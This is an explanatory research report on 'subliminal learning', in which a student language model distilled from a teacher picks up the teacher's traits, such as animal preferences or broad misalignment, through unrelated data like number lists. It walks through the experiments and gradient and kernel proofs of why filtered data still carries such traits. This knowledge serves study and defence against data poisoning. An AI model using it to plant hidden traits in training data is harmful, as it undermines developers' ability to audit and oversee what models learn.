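# When Imitating a Model's Outputs Copies Its Dispositions Beyond the Imitated Task

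## What is copied when one model imitates another?

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to save money, since a small student is cheaper to run than a large teacher and can perform nearly as well on the task. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. In one of their tests, a large network made 67 mistakes reading handwritten digits, and a smaller network with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's outputs, it made 74.

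The researchers then removed every image of a 3 from the student's training set. The student still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test, once they had corrected a single setting that made it answer "3" too rarely. It had learned most of what it needed from the teacher's estimates of how much various other digits looked like a 3.

So a student can learn things from a teacher that its training examples do not contain, such as skill with threes. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) recounts a stranger case, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A language model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained only on those lists developed a preference for owls too. Such a preference is a trait, meaning any measurable disposition of a model, such as a taste, a habit or a tendency to misbehave. Cloud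 and colleagues used the name subliminal learning for the passing of a trait through data whose content has nothing to do with it. Language models increasingly train on text that other models wrote, as *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out, so a trait that nobody meant to pass on could spread this way without anyone seeing it in the data.

### How a student learns from a teacher

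A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It does this with a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights. At each position in the training text a formula, the loss, measures how far the student's probabilities lie from their target. The training program then works out, for every weight, how much a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. That list of sensitivities is the gradient, and a gradient step moves all the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

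$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $\nabla L$ for the gradient of the loss $L$, and $\eta$ for the size of the step.

Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the standard loss for distillation. If the teacher gives token $a$ the probability $q(a)$ and the student gives it $p(a)$, then

$$L = -\sum_a q(a)\,\log p(a),$$

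where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. A model computes a raw score for each token before it turns the scores into probabilities, and the derivation by Hinton and colleagues gives, in the simplest case, a gradient of $p(a) - q(a)$ for each score. If the teacher gives "7" a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.5, the step pushes the student's score for "7" up.

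But the student can change its score for "7" only by changing weights, and many of the same weights also produce its answers about animals. A training step that improves its predictions of the numbers will usually shift those answers a little too. A theorem about a single gradient step partly explains why they shift toward the teacher's answers.

The loss above uses soft labels, meaning the student receives the teacher's full set of probabilities. With hard labels it receives only the token the teacher sampled, and the loss reduces to $-\log p$ of that token. Soft labels hold more information per example. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a good classifier very rarely mistakes a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it makes that mistake many times more often than it mistakes the BMW for a carrot. The hard label "BMW" omits this difference. Hard labels can still teach the student the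 same probabilities, however. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from an AI company, notes that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of them. If the teacher picks "7" six times in ten, a student that sees enough samples can learn the 60% probability.

In both versions so far, the student learns from a fixed stock of text, often the teacher's own. Once the student makes a mistake that the teacher would never make, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a novice gets into. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text and the teacher score each token.

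When the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only probabilities, the teacher produces no text that anyone could inspect, which matters for subliminal learning. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) had students continue ordinary documents from the first 64 tokens, while a teacher with a favourite animal supplied its probabilities at every position. They screened the text for mentions of the animal, but the students still acquired the preference.

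Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, and most of the language-model experiments on this subject avoid it with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. The method freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write it for one table of weights $W_0$ as

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where $B$ is a tall, narrow table, $A$ a short, wide one, $\alpha$ a scaling factor, and $r$, the rank, is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$. A square table with 4,000 rows holds sixteen million weights; at rank 8 the two small tables hold 64,000 between them. On GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, *LoRA* (2021) put the saving in trainable weights at up to 10,000-fold. The difference between a model's weights after training and before it is its displacement, and under LoRA the displacement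 can take only the restricted form $BA$. Whether subliminal learning depends on that restriction is in dispute.

### The number-sequence experiment

Most of what researchers know about subliminal learning in language models comes from one experimental design, which several groups have repeated with small changes.

1. The experimenters take an ordinary chat model, often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and put an instruction (a system prompt) in front of every request. The cat version begins "You love cats. You think about cats all the time" and goes on to ask for answers full of that love. The model with this instruction is the teacher.
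2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers. In an example from Nief and colleagues, the request is "Continue this sequence: 145, 267, 389" and the completion is "412, 533, 654". Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), who repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, collected 30,000 completions from each teacher.
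3. A filter throws out every completion that contains anything except numbers and separators in the requested format. In the original experiments, by Vo and colleagues' account, it removed between 23% and 38% of the data. The experimenters keep 10,000 of the surviving completions, so that every student gets the same amount.
4. A fresh copy of the same chat model, without the instruction about cats, trains on those 10,000 examples. This is the student.
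5. The experimenters ask the student questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word" and count the cats. Nief and colleagues put 50 questions of this sort and sampled 100 answers to each.

How often a student names an animal means little by itself. Models name some animals more than others even before training on number lists, and Nief and colleagues' model initially named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. Training on number lists also changes a model's answers regardless of the lists' source. In one LoRA setting, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves named the wolf in only 1.0% of its answers, well below its starting rate.

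The remedy is a control student, trained in the same way on numbers that the same model generated without the instruction. Any general effect of training on number lists therefore appears in both students. Transfer is how much stronger the trait is in the student of the instructed teacher than in the control. The difference can be large. In one test by van der Weijden and colleagues, where the trait was a liking for Donald Trump, the control student named him in about 0.06% of its answers and the other student in about 78%.

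That is close to the top of the range, and transfer sometimes failed in the same reproduction. After training on numbers generated by teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers, Qwen students became less likely than the control to name their teacher's favorite animal. Ministral 8B, a model from the French company Mistral, showed almost no effect for any trait. Even where transfer occurred, the students sometimes gave invalid answers. Only about half of the Qwen students' answers to the animal questions were still valid one-animal answers, compared with about 99% for the control.

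Even with a control student, it can also be unclear exactly what was copied. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained some students on numbers from a teacher instructed to hate cats. Asked which animal they loved, these students named a cat in 39% of their answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. This looks more like copying the topic of cats than copying a liking for them. With the colour crimson, however, students of a crimson-loving teacher named it as their favourite in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for students of a crimson-hating teacher. A rise in "cat" answers is therefore weaker evidence of a copied preference than it first appears, and most studies have no hating teacher for comparison.

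### Three routes for a trait

A trait can pass from a teacher model to a student model by at least three routes, and the rest of this report is about when each one operates.

The data may display the trait. Vo and colleagues made their owl-loving teachers this way, by training a model on 90 questions whose answers all named the owl. The trained model then named the owl in every test answer. Distillation also passes on a teacher's manner when its text shows it. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier work in which students picked up a teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its accuracy. Any competent student can learn a trait from such data, and a reader or a keyword search can usually find it there. Soft labels are harder to classify because they can show a trait that the text doesn't. The text may never mention a bear while the teacher's probabilities, which the student also sees,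 favour the word "bear". When Tang and colleagues removed the names of ten animals from the loss, transfer fell sharply, though some remained between copies of the same model, so part of what looked subliminal in the text was visible in the labels.

Training data can also be associated with a trait without displaying it. Nief and colleagues cite two cases from earlier work. Models trained on computer code with security holes became broadly misaligned, misbehaving in matters unrelated to code, and models trained on outdated bird names sometimes answered as if they were living in the century the names came from. A keyword filter would find nothing to remove from such data, but any model trained on a wide range of text could make the connection. Blank and colleagues worried that number sequences might have similar associations. A teacher model that prefers cats might favour 9 (for a cat's nine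 lives), 24 (for its whiskers) or the sequence 99 97 116 (which spells "cat" in ASCII). They had a second model flag every sequence with a conceivable link of this kind, but student models trained on the rest still acquired the preference.

The remaining possibility is that the data carry the trait only for a student that resembles the teacher. In that case, a reader or an unrelated model would find nothing about cats in the numbers, but training on them would change this particular student's weights in a way that also changes its answers about animals. Van der Weijden and colleagues provide evidence that is at most suggestive. They trained a simple classifier to tell the teachers' numbers from control numbers, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but a simple classifier can miss a subtle pattern. Experiments that change the student provide better evidence. According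 to Vo and colleagues, transfer in Cloud and colleagues' experiments required the teacher and student to share a base model or closely match in behaviour. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) likewise describes the effect as most consistent when both derive from the same model. Such a pair has a shared starting point, meaning one set of weights from which both were made. A shared starting point is not always necessary, since Tang and colleagues found some transfer through numbers between models that had no starting weights in common.

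Swapping in a different student model is also the most direct way to tell a hint in the data from a signal that depends on the student's own weights. If a model of a different make learns the trait from the same data, the data probably contain something that models in general can pick up. Ordinary prose seems to transmit traits between different models more readily than numbers do. Vo and colleagues cite work in which natural-language data carried a trait between architectures. Many real datasets could transmit traits through hints, weight-dependent signals, or both. Blank and colleagues had a teacher model that preferred tigers paraphrase a public set of instructions and answers. They told it to keep the meaning, then filtered out direct and subtle references to tigers. A student built on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, still picked up the preference. Because they tested only one kind of student,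 we can't tell whether the teacher's wording hinted at tigers to any reader or affected only another copy of Llama.

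## What does a single training step guarantee?

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that suggests why number lists can teach a love of cats only to a student that resembles the teacher. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) restate it in plain words in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*: when teacher and student share their starting weights, one small enough gradient step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, whatever the training inputs were.

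"Toward" has an exact meaning here. A model with a billion weights is a point in a space of a billion dimensions. The teacher's displacement, $D$, is an arrow from the shared starting point to the teacher, and the student's first step is another arrow from the same point. The inner product of two arrows is the sum of their weight-by-weight products. It is positive when the angle between the arrows is under 90 degrees, zero at a right angle and negative beyond that. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) gives a form of the theorem in which the inner product of the student's step and $D$ is never negative.

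### The proof for squared loss

Brockers and colleagues set out the proof for a student that minimises squared error, and it takes only a few lines. Write $w_0$ for the shared starting weights and $f(x; w)$ for the outputs of a model with weights $w$ on input $x$. The teacher's weights are $w_0 + D$. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is a table of how much each output on $x$ changes when each weight changes slightly, measured at $w_0$. If $D$ is small, then

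$$f(x; w_0 + D) \approx f(x; w_0) + J(x)\,D.$$

So $J(x)D$ is the change that the teacher's training made to its outputs on $x$. The student starts at $w_0$ and tries to reduce

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{avg}_x\,\big|f(x; w) - f(x; w_0 + D)\big|^2.$$

At the start, the student's outputs differ from the teacher's by $-J(x)D$, and the gradient of the loss is therefore $-\text{avg}_x\, J(x)^\top J(x) D$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ goes the opposite way:

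$$s = \eta\;\text{avg}_x\, J(x)^\top J(x)\, D.$$

Taking the inner product with $D$ gives

$$D \cdot s = \eta\;\text{avg}_x\,\big|J(x)\,D\big|^2 \;\ge\; 0.$$

An average of squares can't be negative, which completes the proof. The inputs only determine which squares are averaged, so the conclusion holds for number lists, computer code or random noise.

Language models usually train on cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss introduced earlier, instead of squared error. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) gives the corresponding formula for soft labels, which replaces the square with the variance of the teacher's score changes across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability. This variance can't be negative either, and it is zero only if the teacher's training shifted every score by the same amount, which would leave the probabilities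 unchanged. With hard labels, the result holds on average over the tokens the teacher might sample, but a single sample can push the student the other way.

### From weights to traits

A step toward the teacher's weights is not always a step toward each of the teacher's traits. Suppose a model has only two weights, and its score for the number 7 is their sum. The teacher's training raised the first weight by 3 and lowered the second by 1, so $D = (3, -1)$ and the score for 7 rose by 2. The student's step is then proportional to $(2, 2)$, because both weights affect the score equally. Its inner product with $D$ is $6 - 2 = 4$, which is positive, as the theorem requires. But the step raises the second weight, which the teacher's training lowered. If a preference for cats depended on the second weight alone, the student's preference would have moved away from the teacher's.

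This cannot happen, to first order, if the teacher acquired the trait in one gradient step. Let the trait loss be any formula that falls as the trait gets stronger, such as $-\log p$ of the answer "cat", and let $g$ be its gradient at $w_0$. If the teacher took one step of size $\eta_T$ on that loss, then $D = -\eta_T\, g$. For a small step $s$, the student's trait loss changes by about

$$g \cdot s = -\frac{1}{\eta_T}\, D \cdot s = -\frac{\eta}{\eta_T}\;\text{avg}_x\,\big|J(x)\,D\big|^2 \;\le\; 0.$$

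The student's trait loss therefore falls or stays level, even though the student trained on something else. In the two-weight model, a gradient step on a taste that depends only on the second weight would have changed only that weight. With $D = (0, -1)$, the score for 7 falls by 1 and the student's step is proportional to $(-1, -1)$, so its second weight decreases, as the teacher's does.

The guarantee comes from a symmetry between the effects of training on different outputs. If a small training step toward "cat" raises a model's score for "7", an equal step toward "7" raises its score for "cat" by the same amount, because both effects equal the inner product of the same two gradients. So if training the teacher to prefer cats raised its score for "7", training the student to match that higher score also raises the student's score for "cat". The same is true if the teacher's training lowered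 its score for "7", because matching the lower score also raises the student's score for "cat". The link between "cat" and "7" can be an accident of the weights that means nothing to a reader, as long as the teacher and student share it.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of this result for a model's outputs. It uses the neural tangent kernel, which is the overlap between the Jacobians of two inputs and measures how much training on one input changes the output on the other. Training the teacher on the trait changes its unrelated outputs through this kernel, and training the student on those outputs changes the student's trait through the same kernel in the opposite direction. The product of these two effects has the form of a square. Li and colleagues call the one-step teacher an idealization, and it is a severe one, because a real teacher takes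 many steps on many different examples. The sum of those steps may not point along the gradient of any one trait, and when it doesn't, only the weaker result about weights holds.

### What the proof needs

The proof uses the shared starting weights twice. First, they make the two models' original outputs cancel, leaving only the effect of the teacher's training for the student to imitate. Second, they ensure that both factors in $J^\top J$ come from the same Jacobian, which is necessary for the expression to be a square.

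Brockers and colleagues analyzed the effect of a small mismatch between student and teacher, using a small network that classifies images of handwritten digits and has a few spare outputs. The teacher learns the digits, and the student learns only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. When they added random errors to the student's copy of the layer that produces the spare outputs, the formula for the student's step gained a second, asymmetric term. With large enough errors, the inner product of the student's step and the teacher's displacement can be negative. For small errors, the average cosine between the two is divided by $\sqrt{1 + r^2}$, where $r$ is the size of the errors relative to the layer's weights. At $r = 0.5$, this reduces the cosine by about a tenth.

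Madl found in a similar network that when students and teachers started from completely different weights, the predicted overlap was zero or negative for every teacher, and the students' digit reading stayed at chance. But the theorem gives only a sufficient condition for movement toward the teacher, and some transfer happens without it. Brockers and colleagues found that students with new random hidden layers could still learn to read digits, as long as they kept the teacher's output layers.

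The proof also needs both the teacher and the student to take small steps. If the teacher has moved far, its outputs no longer differ from the original ones by $J(x)D$, and the square becomes a product of two different quantities that could have opposite signs. In a small network, Madl measured the cosine between the student's first step and the direction the linear formula predicted. It fell from 0.98 to 0.87 as the teacher's displacement grew, so the approximation got worse but did not fail completely. For the student, the curvature of the trait loss adds a term that grows with the square of the step size and can cancel the gain if the step is too long.

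Plain gradient descent is a more awkward requirement, because hardly anyone trains language models that way. Adam, the usual method, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. On the first step this leaves only the sign of each gradient, so all the weights move by the same amount. This can make the step's inner product with $D$ negative, which breaks the guarantee. Suppose a score equals three times the first weight plus the second and third, and $D = (3, -2, -2)$, so the teacher's score rises by 5. A plain gradient step is proportional to $(15, 5, 5)$, whose inner product with $D$ is $+25$, but Adam's first step is proportional to $(1, 1, 1)$, whose inner product with $D$ is $-1$.

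In the language models that Blank and colleagues tested, students trained with Adam reliably acquired the teacher's preference. Students trained by plain gradient descent, the method the theorem covers, did not, although they reached a similarly low loss on the numbers. This suggests that the theorem is not the main explanation of those experiments, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns one small step and allows its effect to be tiny.

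The student must also be able to change every weight that the teacher's training changed. In the two-weight model with $D = (3, -1)$, a student that can train only its second weight takes a step proportional to $(0, 2)$, whose inner product with $D$ is $-2$. LoRA restricts the student in a comparable way. If teacher and student both train the same LoRA addition from the same start, the proof applies to the weights of that addition. It does not cover a LoRA student whose teacher trained all its weights.

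### What can still go wrong

Madl says the theorem settles whether transfer can happen but not how much. A positive inner product means only that the angle between the student's first step and the teacher's displacement is below 90 degrees, and the angles in these experiments are wide. For one kind of noise image, which Madl had picked in advance as a likely failure, the cosine was 0.056, or an angle of about 87 degrees. Despite this wide angle, the student read 82.5% of the digits correctly after full training. Guessing would give about 10%.

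The effect can also be zero. The student's step has no overlap with $D$ if $J(x)D = 0$ on every training input, that is, if the teacher's training did not change the outputs that the student imitates. Brockers and colleagues argue that an exact zero almost never occurs when the inputs are random noise, but a change too small to matter is easy to produce.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) shows that a student can start from the same weights as its teacher and still pick up almost none of the teacher's changed behaviour. Zhang and Chen trained a network to read digits and recognise clothes, then retrained a copy, the teacher, to confuse trousers with sandals while still reading digits normally. The student started from the original network and learned only to match the teacher's digit scores on digit images. In small convolutional networks, which process an image patch by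 patch, the student picked up practically none of the confusion. In a narrow fully connected network, it confused trousers and sandals at about 41% of the teacher's rate, with wide variation between runs, and in a simulated quantum network at about 95%. The amount of transfer depended on how much of the teacher's change showed up in the digit scores, and Zhang and Chen's calculations from the Jacobian ranked the architectures in the same order as the transfer they observed.

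After the first step, the student has new weights and therefore a new Jacobian, so the next gradient step no longer contains the exact square. Zhang and Chen read the theorem as a local result for this reason. Li and colleagues split the later updates into a part that keeps the form of a square, a part due to the changing Jacobian, and a part due to the teacher's other training examples. They argue that the last two behave like noise and average out over many steps. That is plausible, but it is an assumption and does not follow from the algebra.

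*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) proves that, over a whole training run, the trait ends up stronger if the summed push toward it exceeds the size of all the accumulated disturbances. This is true almost by definition, so the hard part is showing that the condition holds in a given run. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) found experimentally that the imitation gradient and the trait gradient stayed weakly aligned on most steps in a small digit network.

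### Teachers with a system prompt

In the number-sequence experiment, the teacher has an instruction about cats but the same weights the student starts with, so $D = 0$ and the theorem reduces to $0 \ge 0$. The student can still learn, because the instruction changes the teacher's outputs, but there are no different teacher weights for it to move toward. The theorem applies more naturally to teachers whose weights changed through fine-tuning, such as the owl-lovers that Vo and colleagues made.

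One could try to extend the proof by finding a small weight change that reproduces the instruction's effect on both the numbers and the answers about animals, but no general result guarantees that such a change exists. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) gives some reason for caution about the simplest candidate, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations (a steering vector). Students of teachers with an added cat direction developed a close copy of that direction at the same layer. Students of teachers with a cat instruction acquired the preference at least as strongly but showed no such copy at any layer.

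Egan and colleagues do not address this gap. They cite the theorem as grounds for expecting any data from a teacher with a trait to carry that trait, but they give all their teachers traits by system prompt. Their results are also less uniform than the expectation implies. When the teachers summarised news stories, the preference for whales transferred to the student at close to 100%, but the preference for giraffes did not transfer at all.

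## How much is copied if training stays linear?

The theorem covers the student's first step, but a real student takes thousands. Its final weights depend on how its Jacobian changes during training, and nobody has a formula for that change in an ordinary network. If the Jacobian keeps its starting value throughout, however, the student behaves as if it were linear in its weights, and a few lines of algebra give its final weights exactly.

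If training stays linear, the student acquires only the part of the teacher's displacement that changes the imitated outputs on the training inputs. The student can end up with all of a trait, some of it, none of it or its opposite, depending on how the trait is spread over the displacement.

### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose a model trains on one input $x'$, where its outputs fall short of their targets by $r$. With squared error, a gradient step moves the weights by $\eta J(x')^\top r$. The outputs on some other input $x$ then change by about

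$$J(x)\,\big[\eta\, J(x')^\top r\big] = \eta\,K(x,x')\,r, \qquad K(x,x') = J(x)\,J(x')^\top.$$

$K$ is the neural tangent kernel. For each pair of inputs, it is a table with one entry for every pair of outputs. In a language model, for example, one entry measures how much the score for "cat" after a question about animals changes when the model is trained on the score for "7" after a list of numbers.

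The kernel depends on the weights, so it normally changes as the model trains. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that in a fully connected network with random starting weights it stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, explains why: the weights become so numerous that each one barely has to move. This is the lazy regime. If $u$ is the model's displacement, its outputs there are very nearly

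$$f(x; w_0 + u) \approx f(x; w_0) + J(x)\,u.$$

The outputs are linear only in the weights. They can still depend on the text or image in as complicated a way as the original network's outputs did.

### Where the student ends up

Stack the Jacobians of all the training inputs into one tall table $J$, with a row for each imitated output on each input. Teacher and student share their starting weights, so their original outputs cancel as before, and the student's loss is

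$$L(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|J(u - D)\big|^2, \qquad \nabla L = J^\top J\,(u - D).$$

Every gradient step is therefore a weighted sum of the rows of $J$, and the student can never leave the space that those rows span. The loss also has no false bottoms. It can reach zero, since $u = D$ would achieve that, so gradient descent with small steps brings the student to a point where $Ju = JD$. Only one point in the row space satisfies this equation, and it is the orthogonal projection of the teacher's displacement onto that space:

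$$u_{\text{final}} = P D, \qquad P = J^\top (J J^\top)^{-1} J.$$

(If some rows repeat information from others, a generalised inverse replaces the ordinary one.) The same answer follows from a formula that Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, derived for the weights of a linearized network at any time $t$. With the teacher's outputs as targets, it becomes

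$$u(t) = J^\top K^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\eta K t}\big)\,J D,$$

where $K = JJ^\top$ is the kernel over the whole training set. As $t$ grows the exponential vanishes and leaves $PD$.

A direction in weight space is visible if moving along it changes at least one imitated output on at least one training input. The student copies all of the visible part of $D$, written $PD$, and none of the invisible part. The inner product of $D$ with $PD$ is $|PD|^2$, which can't be negative, so the one-step guarantee about weights still holds at the end of training.

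Phuong and Lampert (2019) published a version of this result in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, years before anyone reported subliminal learning. They studied a linear classifier with $d$ weights that start at zero, trained on a teacher's soft labels. With $d$ or more randomly drawn inputs, the student recovers the teacher's weights exactly. With fewer, it ends at the projection of the teacher's weights onto the span of the inputs. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, extend this to a student with any starting weights. Training moves the student's weights by the projection of the initial gap between teacher and student onto the span of the inputs, and leaves them unchanged in directions orthogonal to that span.

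Those students needed no shared starting point, because in a linear classifier the inputs serve as the Jacobian and are the same for every model. A neural network's Jacobian depends on its weights, so the shared starting point matters there. Both papers also use cross-entropy, so the result does not depend on squared error. In a language model, only differences between token scores count as imitated outputs.

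The result depends on plain gradient descent. Another optimiser can match the teacher's outputs equally well but end at different weights, because it can add movement in invisible directions. Suppose a model's only imitated score is three times its first weight plus its second, and $D = (1, 0)$. Gradient descent ends at $(0.9, 0.3)$. Adam, which moves both weights by equal amounts here, ends at $(0.75, 0.75)$. A linear analysis of a student trained with Adam must therefore also describe Adam's steps. For language models, the evidence on optimisers is mixed. Plain gradient descent passed on no preference in Blank and colleagues' tests, but Tang and colleagues report that subliminal learning in their base models, which had no chat training, does not require an adaptive optimiser such as Adam.

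### A model with two weights

In the earlier model with two weights, the score for the number 7 is the sum of the weights. This time, the model's liking for cats is the first weight alone. Both weights start at zero. The only row of the Jacobian is $(1, 1)$, so training always changes the student's two weights by equal amounts, and it stops when their sum matches the teacher's.

If $D = (1, 0)$, the teacher's score rises by 1 and the student ends at $(0.5, 0.5)$, with half the teacher's liking for cats. The score does not show which weight changed, and gradient descent splits the change evenly between the two.

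If $D = (1, -3)$, the teacher's liking for cats still rises by 1, but its score for 7 falls by 2. The student ends at $(-1, -1)$. It has moved toward the teacher, since its inner product with $D$ is 2 and the distance between the models has shrunk from about 3.16 to 2.83. Yet its liking for cats has fallen by 1. More training on the same data can't fix this, because the student already matches the teacher's score exactly and its loss is zero.

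Imitating a second output can make the copy complete. Suppose the student also imitates the score for 8, which is the first weight minus the second. The teacher's scores changed by $-2$ and $4$, and only the displacement $(1, -3)$ produces both changes. The student therefore copies the teacher completely, including its preference for cats.

A trait can also reverse because the teacher and student are built differently. Suppose the teacher with $D = (1, 0)$, whose score for 7 rose by 1, provides the outputs for a student whose score for 7 is the second weight minus the first. To match the target of 1, the student moves to $(-0.5, 0.5)$. It now matches the teacher's score exactly but dislikes cats. The inner product of its move with $D$ is $-0.5$, so it has moved away from the teacher. The guarantee held in the $D = (1, -3)$ example, even though the trait reversed, but it fails here because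 the score depends on the weights differently in the two models.

Limiting which weights the student can train has a similar effect. Dang and colleagues give a formula for a student confined to a subspace, according to which the student copies the part of the gap that is visible from within that subspace. The formula is right if the teacher's displacement also lies in the subspace. Otherwise, training still fits the teacher's whole change in output, using only the weights the student can train. For example, suppose $D = (1, 0)$ and the score is the sum of the weights. A student that can train only its second weight ends at $(0, 1)$, whereas the formula would leave it at zero, with the score unmatched.

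### The share of a trait that comes across

The guarantee concerns the teacher's displacement as a whole, and a trait depends on only one direction within it. With $g$ as the gradient of the trait loss, the teacher's change in that loss splits into two parts:

$$g \cdot D = g \cdot PD + g \cdot (D - PD).$$

The student inherits only the visible part of the teacher's displacement. In the example with $D = (1, -3)$, the visible part lowered the liking for cats by 1 and the invisible part raised it by 2. The teacher's liking for cats therefore rose by 1, while the student's fell by 1.

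Zhang and Chen use the ratio of the student's part to the teacher's total as a measure of how much of a trait can pass:

$$\chi = \frac{g \cdot PD}{g \cdot D}.$$

$\chi$ equals 1 if the student copies the whole trait and 0 if it copies none of it. For the student that imitates the sum of the weights, $\chi$ is 0.5 when $D = (1, 0)$ and $-1$ when $D = (1, -3)$.

The ratio cannot be negative if the teacher acquired the trait in a single gradient step, because $D$ is then proportional to $g$ and the ratio reduces to $|PD|^2/|D|^2$, which lies between 0 and 1. Under linear training, such a trait can be weaker in the student than in the teacher but never reversed, however long the student trains. Reversal can occur only if the teacher's weights also moved for other reasons, as most real teachers' weights do.

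Zhang and Chen calculated the share of the displacement and the share of the trait for the networks they had taught to confuse trousers with sandals. Their formula includes a small correction to damp directions that barely affect the outputs. In the narrow fully connected network, the student matched ten digit scores on 5,000 images. Although this gives 50,000 rows for 3,240 weights, the projection kept only 56% of the length of the teacher's displacement, and $\chi$ was 0.45. One reason is that some weights lead only to the clothing scores, so changing them has no effect on the digit scores for any image.

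The simulated quantum network kept only slightly more of the displacement's length, 67%, but its $\chi$ was 0.95, meaning it kept almost all of the trait. So the distance a student moves toward its teacher is a poor guide to how much of a particular trait it has picked up.

The breadth of imitation made a clear difference in the same calculations. When Zhang and Chen used only 16 digit images, $\chi$ was 0.11 for the narrow network and 0.73 for the quantum one. In the broadest case, an ordinary network's student imitated six spare outputs on 102,400 images of random noise. The projection kept 97% of the displacement's length, and $\chi$ was 0.93.

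The full-data values are also close to the 41% and 95% transfer that actual training produced in these two networks. The match for the narrow network is weak evidence, because its calculated value has an error of ±0.17 and a share of a gradient is a different quantity from a share of mistaken answers.

### What a student copies first

The projection is what a student reaches if it trains forever. Along the way it copies some directions much faster than others. A student's first step is proportional to $J^\top J D$, which weights each visible direction by how strongly it affects the imitated outputs. In the finished projection every visible direction counts in full. (The angle between the first step and $D$ is the basis of Madl's attempt to predict transfer before training.)

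Jacot and colleagues showed that convergence is fastest along the largest components of the kernel. After time $t$, a fraction $e^{-\eta \lambda t}$ of a direction of strength $\lambda$ remains to be copied. If one direction has strength 100 and another has strength 1, the student will have copied about 5% of the second by the time it has copied 99% of the first.

A trait can therefore reverse early in training and recover later. Suppose a student imitates both scores of the teacher with $D = (1, -3)$, but the score for 7 is multiplied by ten so that it dominates the loss. The student first moves toward $(-1, -1)$, and its liking for cats drops to about $-0.9$, so it would dislike cats if training stopped there. The weaker score then gradually pulls the student toward $(1, -3)$, where the liking is $+1$.

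Stopping early also widens any imbalance the teacher has between strong and weak directions. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) proves that when a linear student and its teacher have converged equally well along a strong direction, the student has a strictly smaller component along a weak one. This is because the teacher stopped before fully learning the weak direction, and the student learns only part of what the teacher learned. If the teacher learns half of the weak component and the student learns half of that, the student ends up with a quarter of it. A short distillation run is therefore most likely to miss traits that depend on weak directions.

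### The cross-task kernel

Li and colleagues track the outputs, rather than the weights as the projection does. Their calculation separates three factors that determine how much of a skill transfers. They use a digit network like the one Brockers and colleagues analyzed, in which the student imitates only the teacher's spare outputs on images of noise. The digit scores and the spare outputs come from separate layers on top of a shared body. If $b(x)$ is the body's final activations, the ten digit scores are $z(x) = W_z\, b(x)$ and the spare outputs are $h(x) = W_h\, b(x)$.

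Let the teacher take one gradient step on one digit image $x_o$, and let $e$ be the gradient of its loss with respect to the ten digit scores. Its displacement is $D = -\eta_T J_z(x_o)^\top e$, where $J_z$ and $J_h$ are the Jacobians of the two sets of outputs. On a noise image $x_u$, this step changes the teacher's spare outputs by

$$J_h(x_u)\,D = -\eta_T\, M^\top e, \qquad M = J_z(x_o)\,J_h(x_u)^\top.$$

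$M$ is the cross-task kernel: the part of the neural tangent kernel that links digit scores on one image to spare outputs on another. The student now takes one step to match the changed spare outputs, and the effect travels back through the same kernel. Its digit scores on $x_o$ change by

$$\Delta z = \eta\, J_z(x_o)\,J_h(x_u)^\top J_h(x_u)\,D = -\eta\,\eta_T\, M M^\top e.$$

The direction that lowers the digit loss is $-e$, and the inner product of $\Delta z$ with $-e$ is $\eta\,\eta_T\,|M^\top e|^2$. This can't be negative, because matrices of the form $MM^\top$ are positive semi-definite, so they never turn a vector by more than 90 degrees. The student's prediction on $x_o$ therefore improves or stays the same, even though the student was trained on neither the image nor its label.

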